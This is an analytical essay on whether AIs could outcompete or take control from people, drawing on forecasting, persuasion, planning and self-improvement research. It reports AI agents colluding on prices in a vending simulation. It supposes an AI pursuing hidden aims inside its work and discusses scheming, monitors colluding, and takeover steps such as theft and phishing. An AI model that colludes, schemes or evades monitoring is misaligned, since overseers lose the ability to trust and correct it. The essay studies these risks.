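Unlike von Neumann, an AI can also be copied, and a company with enough computers could run 100,000 copies of it. They would still need uranium and somewhere to enrich it, and they might all make the same mistakes. But together they could do a huge amount of thinking, even if no copy were smarter than a good human scientist. If human power comes mostly from many minds sharing what they know, a large number of ordinary AIs could be more dangerous than one genius.

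Corporations already combine thousands of minds and do things no individual could. Grace points out that their goals don't match humanity's, yet people mostly keep them under control. This may be because their human employees can refuse orders, quit or talk to journalists. A corporation staffed by AIs might not have that safeguard.

Power also depends on who gets paid. Grace expects that people will own most AIs and sell their work, so the owners would get the money while society gained the knowledge. The AIs would gain influence only if people gave them some, or if they served their own goals while doing their jobs. Her example is an AI that writes advertisements and slips in something that helps it slightly. This would be slow, but it wouldn't require an AI to outthink all of society.

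We can't tell from the human data how much power AIs far smarter than people would gain. If we extend the curve from the parliament example upwards, a person at about +14.5 would be certain to get a seat, and anyone above that would have a chance of more than 100 per cent, which is impossible. The real curve has to bend somewhere, perhaps at the point where a candidate has plenty of good ideas and lacks only votes.

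Assuming that the returns to intelligence stay as modest as they look among people could be just as wrong. An observer in Alice's time would have seen clever and dull people living in much the same way, and might have concluded that intelligence was nearly useless, missing what people could do once they had saved up enough discoveries. The men in the Swedish data also differed from AIs in ways unrelated to test scores. They could vote, own property and run for office, but they could not copy themselves.

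## Can people using AI tools keep up with an AI that makes its own long-term plans?

In 2022, Barak and Edelman imagined two competing firms. One has a human chief executive who relies on AI engineers and AI advisers. In the other, AIs do everything, including the chief executive's job. Barak and Edelman argued that the AI chief executive would give the second firm little advantage, if any.

They expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of scientific discovery. They doubt only that it would also be superior at long-term strategy, and the Swedish test scores are part of their evidence. Their argument doesn't depend on how quickly a superior AI appears, so it counts against a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden takeover.

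### Short-term and long-term AI

Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it takes about as much planning as taking over the world, over a similar length of time and among a similar number of other people and AIs. Choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, while designing a bridge, winning at chess and picking shares for next week are short-term ones. People can judge a bridge design before it is built, but they can't be confident in a ten-year strategy until the company has tried it. A short-term AI can still act in the world, for instance by driving a car or trading shares.

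Human jobs are harder to divide into short-term and long-term work. Barak and Edelman count scientists' work as short-term because each paper can stand alone. A reader of their essay objected that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work. Grigori Perelman completed the proof about twenty years later.

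According to Barak and Edelman, AIs can take control from humans only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second is that in several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. They think the second is necessary because people will have AIs with short-term goals to help them. A hostile AI would have to overpower people who have those tools, which is harder than overpowering people today.

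The second hypothesis seems necessary if AIs have to win a contest against people, but people can also give control away. A company might let an AI set its strategy because the AI is cheaper than human managers, even if it plans no better than they do.

### The adviser and the chief executive

The main argument against the second hypothesis is that extra cognitive ability helps less as plans get longer. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to resemble the weather, where even the best model loses its advantage over others when forecasting far enough ahead. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to predict. They think AI will be most useful in this middle range. An AI might therefore be a far better engineer than a human, but only a slightly better chief executive.

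Barak and Edelman then compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser would simulate the effects of a decision and explain its recommendation in terms people can check. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human chief executive would decide. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons that depend on millions of possible continuations. The company would benefit only if it trusted the AI and stuck to the strategy for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in a world much less predictable than chess, and they doubt that sensible company boards would trust an AI so blindly.

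They also argue that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Physicists took a long time to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. An AI might similarly find a plan that no person could have found and then explain it to people. This argument is more convincing for physics than for business strategy, because students can test quantum mechanics in a laboratory. A board can follow every step of a ten-year plan and still not know whether customers will behave as the plan assumes.

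### Comparing AIs with people who have tools

Grace also thinks that AI should be compared with humans who have the best tools available. An AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

Grace sees three advantages an independent AI might keep. First, developers might be unable to build an equivalent tool without producing an agent with its own goals. Second, an agent can fit every part of a job to the final aim, while a tool that handles one part has no information about that aim. Third, using an ability in one's own mind is smoother than using a separate tool. Someone quick at mental arithmetic might buy cheaper groceries than someone who needs a calculator, but Grace doubts that the first person would choose a better mortgage, since getting out a calculator takes almost no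 time compared with the decision. If she is right, people with tools would fall behind mostly in fast, minor tasks, and less in large, slow ones such as setting strategy.

Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI that people could use AI to resist a takeover, much as anyone can avoid a humiliating defeat by a chess program by running a copy of it and playing its recommended moves. That should win about half the games. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to match it within months, so a hostile AI would have to outsmart people advised by the second-best AI.

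However, a chess player who plays only the moves a program recommends is no longer choosing them. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. But Barak and Edelman themselves note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a very strong program. They presume that the human partner would now be superfluous. If the same happened in business, a human chief executive could match an AI rival only by approving whatever an AI adviser suggested, so an AI would be making the company's plans.

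Competition would probably push people out of the smaller decisions first. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 price changes a day and a manager needs five minutes to check each one. The company would need more than ten managers to check them all, and a rival that skips the checks saves their salaries and reacts sooner. Checking one ten-year strategy costs much less. But an AI that chooses the suppliers, the prices and the candidates for every job may leave the chief executive with few realistic strategies to choose from.

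Grace points out, however, that employers have a reason to prefer people with tools even if they perform slightly worse, because employers can't be sure what an AI values or how it will behave. She still thinks AIs that were only mildly better than people might outcompete them, but more slowly. The slower pace would give governments more time to respond, for example by subsidising human involvement.

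### Advantages that add up

The reader comments on Barak and Edelman's essay include the simpler objection that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. They don't claim to have proved this, and their argument concerns what is likely. Even if such a strategy exists, it would help an AI take over only if it led to power and opponents couldn't copy or block it.

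The AI might need only a simple plan, such as breaking into computers and stealing money, if it could carry out each step better than people could. Barak and Edelman reply that people could use short-term AIs to defend themselves. For instance, AI might help programmers write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure.

AI Impacts argues that when detailed prediction fails, planners fall back on simple rules, and finding good rules also takes skill. Anyone can now buy a fund that tracks the whole stock market, but stock markets existed for more than three centuries before the public could buy one. AI Impacts concludes that uncertainty lowers the benefit of extra intelligence without lowering the skill needed for the best possible performance. A smarter planner might find useful rules that nobody knows yet, although rivals could copy a simple rule once they saw it working.

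Small advantages can also grow over time, which doesn't happen in a weather forecast. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 11 per cent. After thirty years, the second is about 31 per cent larger. Its managers only have to make slightly better decisions each year, without foreseeing anything thirty years ahead. So even if Barak and Edelman are right about prediction, an AI could gain a lot over a long period by being good at short-term decisions. Whether a human-led company kept up would depend on how well its people used their own AIs.

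### Training on long tasks

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train an AI to carry out long tasks. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries different actions and the developers' software rewards the successful attempts. If the reward comes only after $H$ steps, and each step has a probability $p$ of leading to a dead end, then the chance of reaching the reward is

$$P = (1-p)^H$$

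With a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step, about 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000, so the AI almost never receives a reward to learn from. AlphaZero could learn chess because a game allows few moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try another, whereas a company can't go back a year to try a different merger.

They therefore expected developers to train powerful AIs on short-term objectives, which needn't produce long-term goals. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word or part of a word in human writing. After ten repetitions of "blah", the next word is easy to predict. A model that tried to maximise its total score on its own text might start repeating "blah", because high scores later would make up for a few low scores at first. GPT-3 doesn't do this,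 because its training scored each prediction separately.

This reasoning is weaker for an AI whose developers reward it for the result of a whole project. Companies have a motive to train AIs that way. For instance, a business could reward a programming AI either when reviewers like its code or when the code has increased sales six months later. If rewarding sales produced better code, companies that did so would gain an advantage, and they would be training the AI to care about a more distant result.

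AIs have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI. It then fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the time the experts took. The AI's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length, measured in expert time, at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent.

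*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

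The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and the use of software tools. Barak and Edelman's formula shows why recovery matters so much. With a 1 per cent risk of a dead end at each step, an AI has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it learns to recover from nine out of ten of those dead ends, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent and it has an even chance of completing 693. The formula still holds, but $p$ can fall a long way. METR's results don't show how developers achieved these improvements. They may have trained the AIs on long tasks directly, or skills learned on shorter tasks may have carried over.

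### From sixteen hours to ten years

According to METR (2026), a 16-hour horizon means that an AI can replace 16 hours of human work with a 50 per cent chance of success, not that it can work alone for 16 hours. METR adds that the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The measurements are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range from under 2 hours to over 20.

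The problem gets worse for the longest tasks. In a March analysis of its methods, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent AIs by up to 35 per cent. METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The result for Mythos Preview therefore shows that it passed a certain point, but not by how much.

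A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings from 16 hours. At one doubling every seven months, AIs would reach that length in roughly four years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and at that rate it would take about 20 months. Nobody knows whether either trend will continue.

Even then, the measurement would cover a year of software work rather than a plan that unfolds over years. METR can grade its tasks, which makes them short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition. A programmer can also throw away a failed attempt and start again from the same point, which is harder to do after a failed merger has changed the company. A ten-year plan might contain only a few weeks of thinking, followed by years of waiting to see how customers and competitors respond. Even an AI that could attempt thousands of programming tasks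 overnight would have to wait ten years to learn how such a plan turned out.

People also find it hard to practise long-term planning. A chief executive completes very few ten-year plans in a career and can't rerun any of them. An AI could at least study the histories of thousands of other companies. So the difficulty of practising long plans makes it hard to predict how good AIs will become at them, but it doesn't show that people will keep up.

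### AIs that run shops

Small businesses offer a more direct test. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office to see how well an AI could manage and acquire economic resources. Futurism describes a similar experiment at a newspaper, where one AI ran a kiosk and a second acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000. The AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business ended in financial ruin despite the second AI's oversight.

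Later AIs have done better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an AI runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The AI has to manage stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it, and deal with missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version with three AIs, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

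These results show that AIs can keep a simple business going through many changes, at least in simulation. But a vending machine produces sales figures every day, so running one is closer to a long series of short-term tasks than to choosing a strategy whose results take years to appear. The three AIs also competed only with each other. To test Barak and Edelman's claim, researchers would have to give the same business to people with AI advisers and see whether they or the AIs made more money.

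*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the office project had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. This shows that some owners will delegate the management of a business to an AI before anyone has settled whether AIs manage better than people, though it isn't evidence that they do.

### Barak's later argument

Barak now teaches at Harvard and works on alignment at OpenAI, trying to make AI systems do what people intend. He still argues that people can keep control, but his reasons have changed. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that AI would reach roughly human level within two to four years and that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals. He compared it to North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is now poor and isolated.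 The damage a hostile AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He thinks "we'd be doomed" if it were the only superintelligence and wanted to destroy humanity.

This argument could work even if intelligence were extremely useful for long-term planning, if people had enough AI on their side. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up* (2026), Barak accepts that a much more intelligent player could predict an opponent's strategy and find moves the opponent didn't know existed. He hopes to prevent this by ensuring that responsible people and institutions have much more computing power than hostile ones.

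He also describes an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. He says the model can clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". The 2022 essay claimed only that AI wouldn't have much of an advantage at such plans, and a mathematical proof is a poor test of that claim because people can check it as soon as it is finished.

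Barak's current case depends heavily on using AIs to monitor other AIs. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he calls this ability perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far. He thinks monitoring works because current AIs rarely scheme, which means pretending to do a task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. They may cut corners or misunderstand, but an AI asked to watch for misconduct generally tries to do so. He accepts that more capable AIs might start to scheme, and that monitoring would be useless if the monitors all colluded.

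Monitors can also fail together without colluding. Suppose three AIs each miss one dangerous plan in ten. All three will miss only one plan in a thousand if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. Companies often build several products on the same underlying AI, so a human chief executive who consults three AI advisers may get the same mistake from all of them. Using AIs from different developers should help, although they learn from much of the same writing.

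AIs from different developers can still cooperate against people's interests. In the vending competition that Vending Times reports, three AIs from different companies began coordinating prices by email, although they knew each other only by pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol had suggested a minimum price but soon started selling below it.

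## How much room is there above human level in forecasting, persuasion and strategy?

People with AI tools can keep up with an independent AI most easily at tasks with little headroom, where the best humans already perform almost as well as anything could. Grace describes several ways to guess a task's headroom before a machine has tried it.

There is probably little room above human level in a task if people know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. For example, a machine can't solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably than people already do. There can also be little room because further improvement soon becomes too hard. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. The European weather centre ECMWF reports that entrants in its AI forecasting competition still struggle to beat the historical average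 when forecasting three to four weeks ahead.

There is probably a lot of room above human level in tasks where people use clumsy methods. Grace, for example, notices that she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. There also tends to be a lot of room in tasks where working twice as fast is twice as good and thinking takes up most of the time.

Grace imagines what would happen if there were little room above human level in the tasks that matter. AIs would write much better advertisements, but people would soon learn to resist them. Companies would try a few new tricks on each other until everyone recognised them. Plots could become only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelmed the planners. Science would have a brief golden age, then slow down again once researchers had made the newly easy discoveries.

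### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly, with people still in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy.

They think the debate should be about power instead of intelligence, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Barak and Edelman, they attribute humanity's power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than better brains, and they count AI among those tools. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with AI's help, so they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

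They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, for instance by giving each system access only to what it needs for its task.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that chess is an exception, since a human partner now adds almost nothing to a chess program. But they think few real tasks are like chess, because few require long calculations at high speed. When people need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build a narrow automated tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

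In many other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be held back by *irreducible error*, the mistakes that nobody could avoid because events are partly random. They think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They say they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

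The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, rejected this outlook in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that AI could spread much faster than earlier technologies and that superintelligence is a real possibility.

Chance must limit how accurate forecasting can be, but there is no obvious reason why the limit should be near the ability of today's best forecasters. The limit is certainly well above ordinary human performance. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) found that *superforecasters*, people who have proved exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

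### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AIs predict the same events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), each cup has about fifty questions, and humans took the first two places in spring 2026, ahead of an AI from the startup Preseen.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the forecasting contest for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of entrants predicted things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Entrants scored more points the closer their predictions were to the truth and the longer those predictions stayed close. Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing power and data. It beat the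 AIs of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a forecasting contest that was fairly close two weeks before the end. On 20 August, an AI led with 661 points and a human was second with 621. A second AI had overtaken that human by the finish. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen.

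Winning the cup doesn't establish that an AI is better than the best people. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot with only about fifty questions. Many entrants also answer only a few. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports that one of Metaculus's own, simpler bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring cup, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. But it also came 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters, which puts it in the bottom half.

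### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a better test in which ten of its professional forecasters compete as a team against the ten best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bots' score against the professionals is

$$S = 100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

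where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave the event. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

The table gives the average scores for six tournaments from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into roughly the probability the bots would have given an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 60 per cent.

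| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast where the professionals said 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54 per cent |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55 per cent |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50 per cent |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49 per cent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3 per cent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8 per cent |

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed nearly the whole gap with the professionals. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The gap in the summer was so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time. The best individual professionals still had an advantage in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

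ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute test that compares AIs with superforecasters, gives a similar result. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July. On questions drawn from prediction markets and similar sites, which often require judgement about one-off events, a system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

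But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AIs have since answered different questions. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 that the comparison isn't a head-to-head contest. The institute accepts that its method becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

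Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction still holds, since no AI has clearly beaten a team of the best human forecasters. Their explanation for it is much less certain. Scores would be close together if people and AIs had both reached the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if AIs were just passing human level and still improving. The change from spring to summer was too small to show whether the bots are still gaining.

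These tournaments would also struggle to detect a small lead. Suppose the evidence justifies giving each of many events an 85 per cent chance, but the professionals say 80. An ideal forecaster who said 85 would on average beat them by

$$100\left[0.85\ln\frac{0.85}{0.80} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.20}\right] \approx 0.84$$

points per question. In the spring test, which compared the teams on 99 questions, the plausible range for the bots' true score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. An AI with a lead of 0.84 could easily have looked no better than the professionals.

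A lead that small could still be worth a lot of money. Someone who pays 80 cents for a bet that has an 85 per cent chance of paying a dollar earns 6.25 per cent on average. An AI that found many such bets could grow rich, at least until its own betting moved the prices. The startup FutureSearch uses its AI to look for such bets, and the Hindustan Times reports that its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6 per cent between June and September. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this gain is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds, because with enough people betting, a few will make a fortune by luck.

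AI's clearest advantage in forecasting so far is its price. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if the AI were no more accurate, a company could buy thousands of its forecasts for the price of one from superforecasters.

### Can AI persuade people against their own interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their second prediction to persuading people against their own interest because they think easier tests are misleading. They criticise *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, and they had nothing to lose by believing it. In others, an AI tried to persuade them to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

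*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, compared AI with much stronger opponents. AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

This is good evidence that there is room above human level in persuasion, because canvassers persuade people for a living and the donors gave up something they could have kept. But people who give to a good cause may be glad they did, so the donations don't show that AI can persuade people to harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 test also applies here.

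A threefold advantage would matter more to an AI that could approach many people. Suppose a human con artist has a 1 per cent chance of persuading any given employee to hand over a password, and an AI has a 3 per cent chance. If each approaches one employee, both will almost certainly fail. If each approaches a hundred, the human has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one password, and the AI about a 95 per cent chance. But the employees might warn each other after the first few attempts, or use their own AIs to screen messages.

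The prediction is difficult to test directly, because researchers can't ethically talk people into ruining themselves. They could instead give volunteers some money, have human and AI advisers recommend a bad investment, and refund the losses afterwards. The volunteers wouldn't know about the refund in advance. This would measure how well each adviser could get people to act against their interest when the stakes were small, but it wouldn't show whether an AI could talk a soldier into helping with a coup.

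"Against their own interest" is also hard to define. A lonely man who sends his savings to a fraudster believes he is helping someone who loves him. An AI wouldn't need to persuade people to knowingly act against their interest if it could change what they thought was in their interest. It might not need to deceive them either. An employee who gives an AI more authority because it does good work may benefit from that decision, even if many such decisions eventually leave people with little control.

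### Starting a game without a knight

In *odds chess*, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, so Timothy B. Lee's objection to chess comparisons, that both sides start with equal pieces, doesn't apply. In 2007, the chess program Rybka played a match against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each game a pawn down, and won 5½ to 2½. Programs have since become much stronger, and versions of Leela Chess Zero designed for handicap games have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

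A program that starts without a knight can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Suppose the program is 1,000 Elo points stronger than a grandmaster, and the missing knight lowers its effective rating by 600. (These numbers are invented, and the real effect of a missing knight depends on how good the players are.) The program still has a 400-point lead, so it should score about 91 per cent of the available points. If the grandmaster instead copies his moves from an equally strong program, the first program should score only about 3 per cent, because it still has the handicap but no longer has an advantage in skill.

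Odds chess therefore gives some support to both sides of the debate. A large enough advantage in skill can overcome a serious lack of resources, as people who fear a takeover expect. But if the other side has tools of similar strength, that advantage may not overcome even a modest lack of resources, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

The lesson from chess is limited because players can see the whole board and know exactly what every move will do. Someone plotting to take over a country would not know what its intelligence services had found out or whether its soldiers would obey orders. A chess program can also practise on millions of games at no risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AlphaZero surpassed people at chess after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and collecting data, but that took over two decades because mistakes on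 the road can kill people.

Ehlvest couldn't bring in another queen or unplug Rybka when he was losing, whereas a government could call on its allies or cut the power to a data centre. But the rules of chess also protected him, because Rybka couldn't add pieces to make up for its handicap. An AI that started at a disadvantage could earn money or win allies before it challenged anyone.

Fantasy football has some of the uncertainty that chess lacks. Each week, managers pick a team of real footballers and score points based on how those players perform. *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (Reuters, 2026) reports on seven teams run on instructions from AI chatbots in the English Premier League's official game. Over the first eight rounds of the season, they averaged 499 points, compared with 502 for the average human. The top 1,000 players scored about 75 points more than the chatbots.

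The chatbots were as disciplined about transfers as the best managers, but worse at choosing a captain, whose points count double. Jonas Sand Labakk, a former champion, thinks the models err most on injuries, rotation and club managers' choices about who will play. A cleverer AI might guess these a little better, but a source inside the club would probably help more.

Part of the top 1,000's 75-point lead may be due to luck rather than skill. More than 13 million teams entered the previous season. If Reuters picked the top 1,000 by their scores over the same eight rounds, many of them will have been lucky as well as good. An AI designed specifically for the game finished the previous season 67,829th, in the top 0.5 per cent.

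### Abilities that nobody has measured

In tests so far, AI is far above human level in chess, nearly three times as effective as professionals at one kind of fundraising, and about as good as the best people at forecasting a few months ahead. Nobody has comparable results for several other abilities that would matter in a takeover.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting events years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously. Developers can partly avoid the wait by giving an AI only the information available before some past event and asking it to predict the outcome. They can then change its instructions and run the test again, which they couldn't do with a person who remembered the answer. But the test is useless if the AI has already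 learned the outcome from its training data.

Another is predicting the effects of one's own actions. A planner needs *conditional forecasts*, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AIs were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions and were working on a better test.

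An accurate conditional forecast can still be bad advice. A fire that gets ten fire engines will probably do more damage than one that gets two, because cities send more engines to bigger fires. An AI that used this forecast to decide how to limit damage would send fewer engines. To plan well, it would have to work out how the engines themselves affect the damage, and a high score in the Metaculus Cup doesn't show that it can.

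There is also no public measure of how AI compares with human commanders in planning a war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. So their argument that people already perform near the limit doesn't cover war, where being slightly better than an opponent might matter most.

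## What does the sudden takeover story need intelligence to do?

The sudden takeover story has three steps, each of which depends on something different. First, AI improves AI very quickly. Then whoever is in front pulls far ahead of everyone else. Finally, the leader turns that advantage into physical power before anyone else can react.

| Step | What must be steep | Main sceptical arguments |
|---|---|---|
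| AI rapidly improves AI | Returns to reinvestment | Ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes computing power |
| The leader pulls far ahead | Returns to reinvestment, steep enough to outrun rivals | Rivals improve too, and people have AI tools |
| The lead becomes physical power | Returns to intelligence in engineering, strategy and persuasion | Slow experiments, chaos, and the modest power of clever people |

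### When does a feedback loop speed up?

A self-improvement loop depends on each round adding to the capacity for the next. People often picture a single program rewriting its own code, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can also run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers.

Suppose AIs do all the research, the first doubling of their capability takes a year, and each doubling lets them do twice as much research per month. The table shows how long each doubling takes, depending on how quickly the research gets harder.

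| Research needed, compared with the doubling before | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

In general, let $f$ be how many times as much research the next doubling needs, and $s$ how many times as much research the improved AIs get done. Then

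$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for this one}} = \frac{f}{s}$$

The loop accelerates if $f$ is smaller than $s$ and slows if $f$ is larger. In this example $s$ is 2, so the loop slows if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last.

In theory, the top row reaches infinite capability after 48 months, but in reality some resource would run out first. The row also shows that an accelerating loop can still be slow. To fit the same explosion into one month, the AIs would have to complete the first doubling in about a week.

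### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. Fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

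Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He thinks the problems themselves get harder, so using AIs as researchers wouldn't remove the difficulty. Bottlenecks and physical limits would slow progress further, since better hardware requires mines, factories and power, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.

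He also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with computing power. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

In Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The model relies on AI getting easier to improve as it gets smarter. Bostrom supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. By 2014, it took eighteen times as much research to double the number of transistors on a chip as it had in 1971.

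A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, defends the idea of an intelligence explosion by pointing out that progress can accelerate even if every doubling is harder than the last. AIs only have to increase their research output faster than the difficulty rises, as in the top row of the table.

Thorstad's own figures for chips help this defence. Research rose eighteenfold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If every doubling had also made chip researchers 20 per cent more productive, their progress would have accelerated. Rising difficulty therefore doesn't settle the question unless we also measure how much more research each improvement makes possible. Thorstad's point about straight-line gains may be more damaging, because it suggests that $s$ could be small.

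The commenter also argues that an explosion wouldn't be so extraordinary, because economic growth has sped up over the long run. But population growth, which helped drive that acceleration, has since slowed. AI workers might make up for the slowdown, though that is close to assuming what the commenter wants to show.

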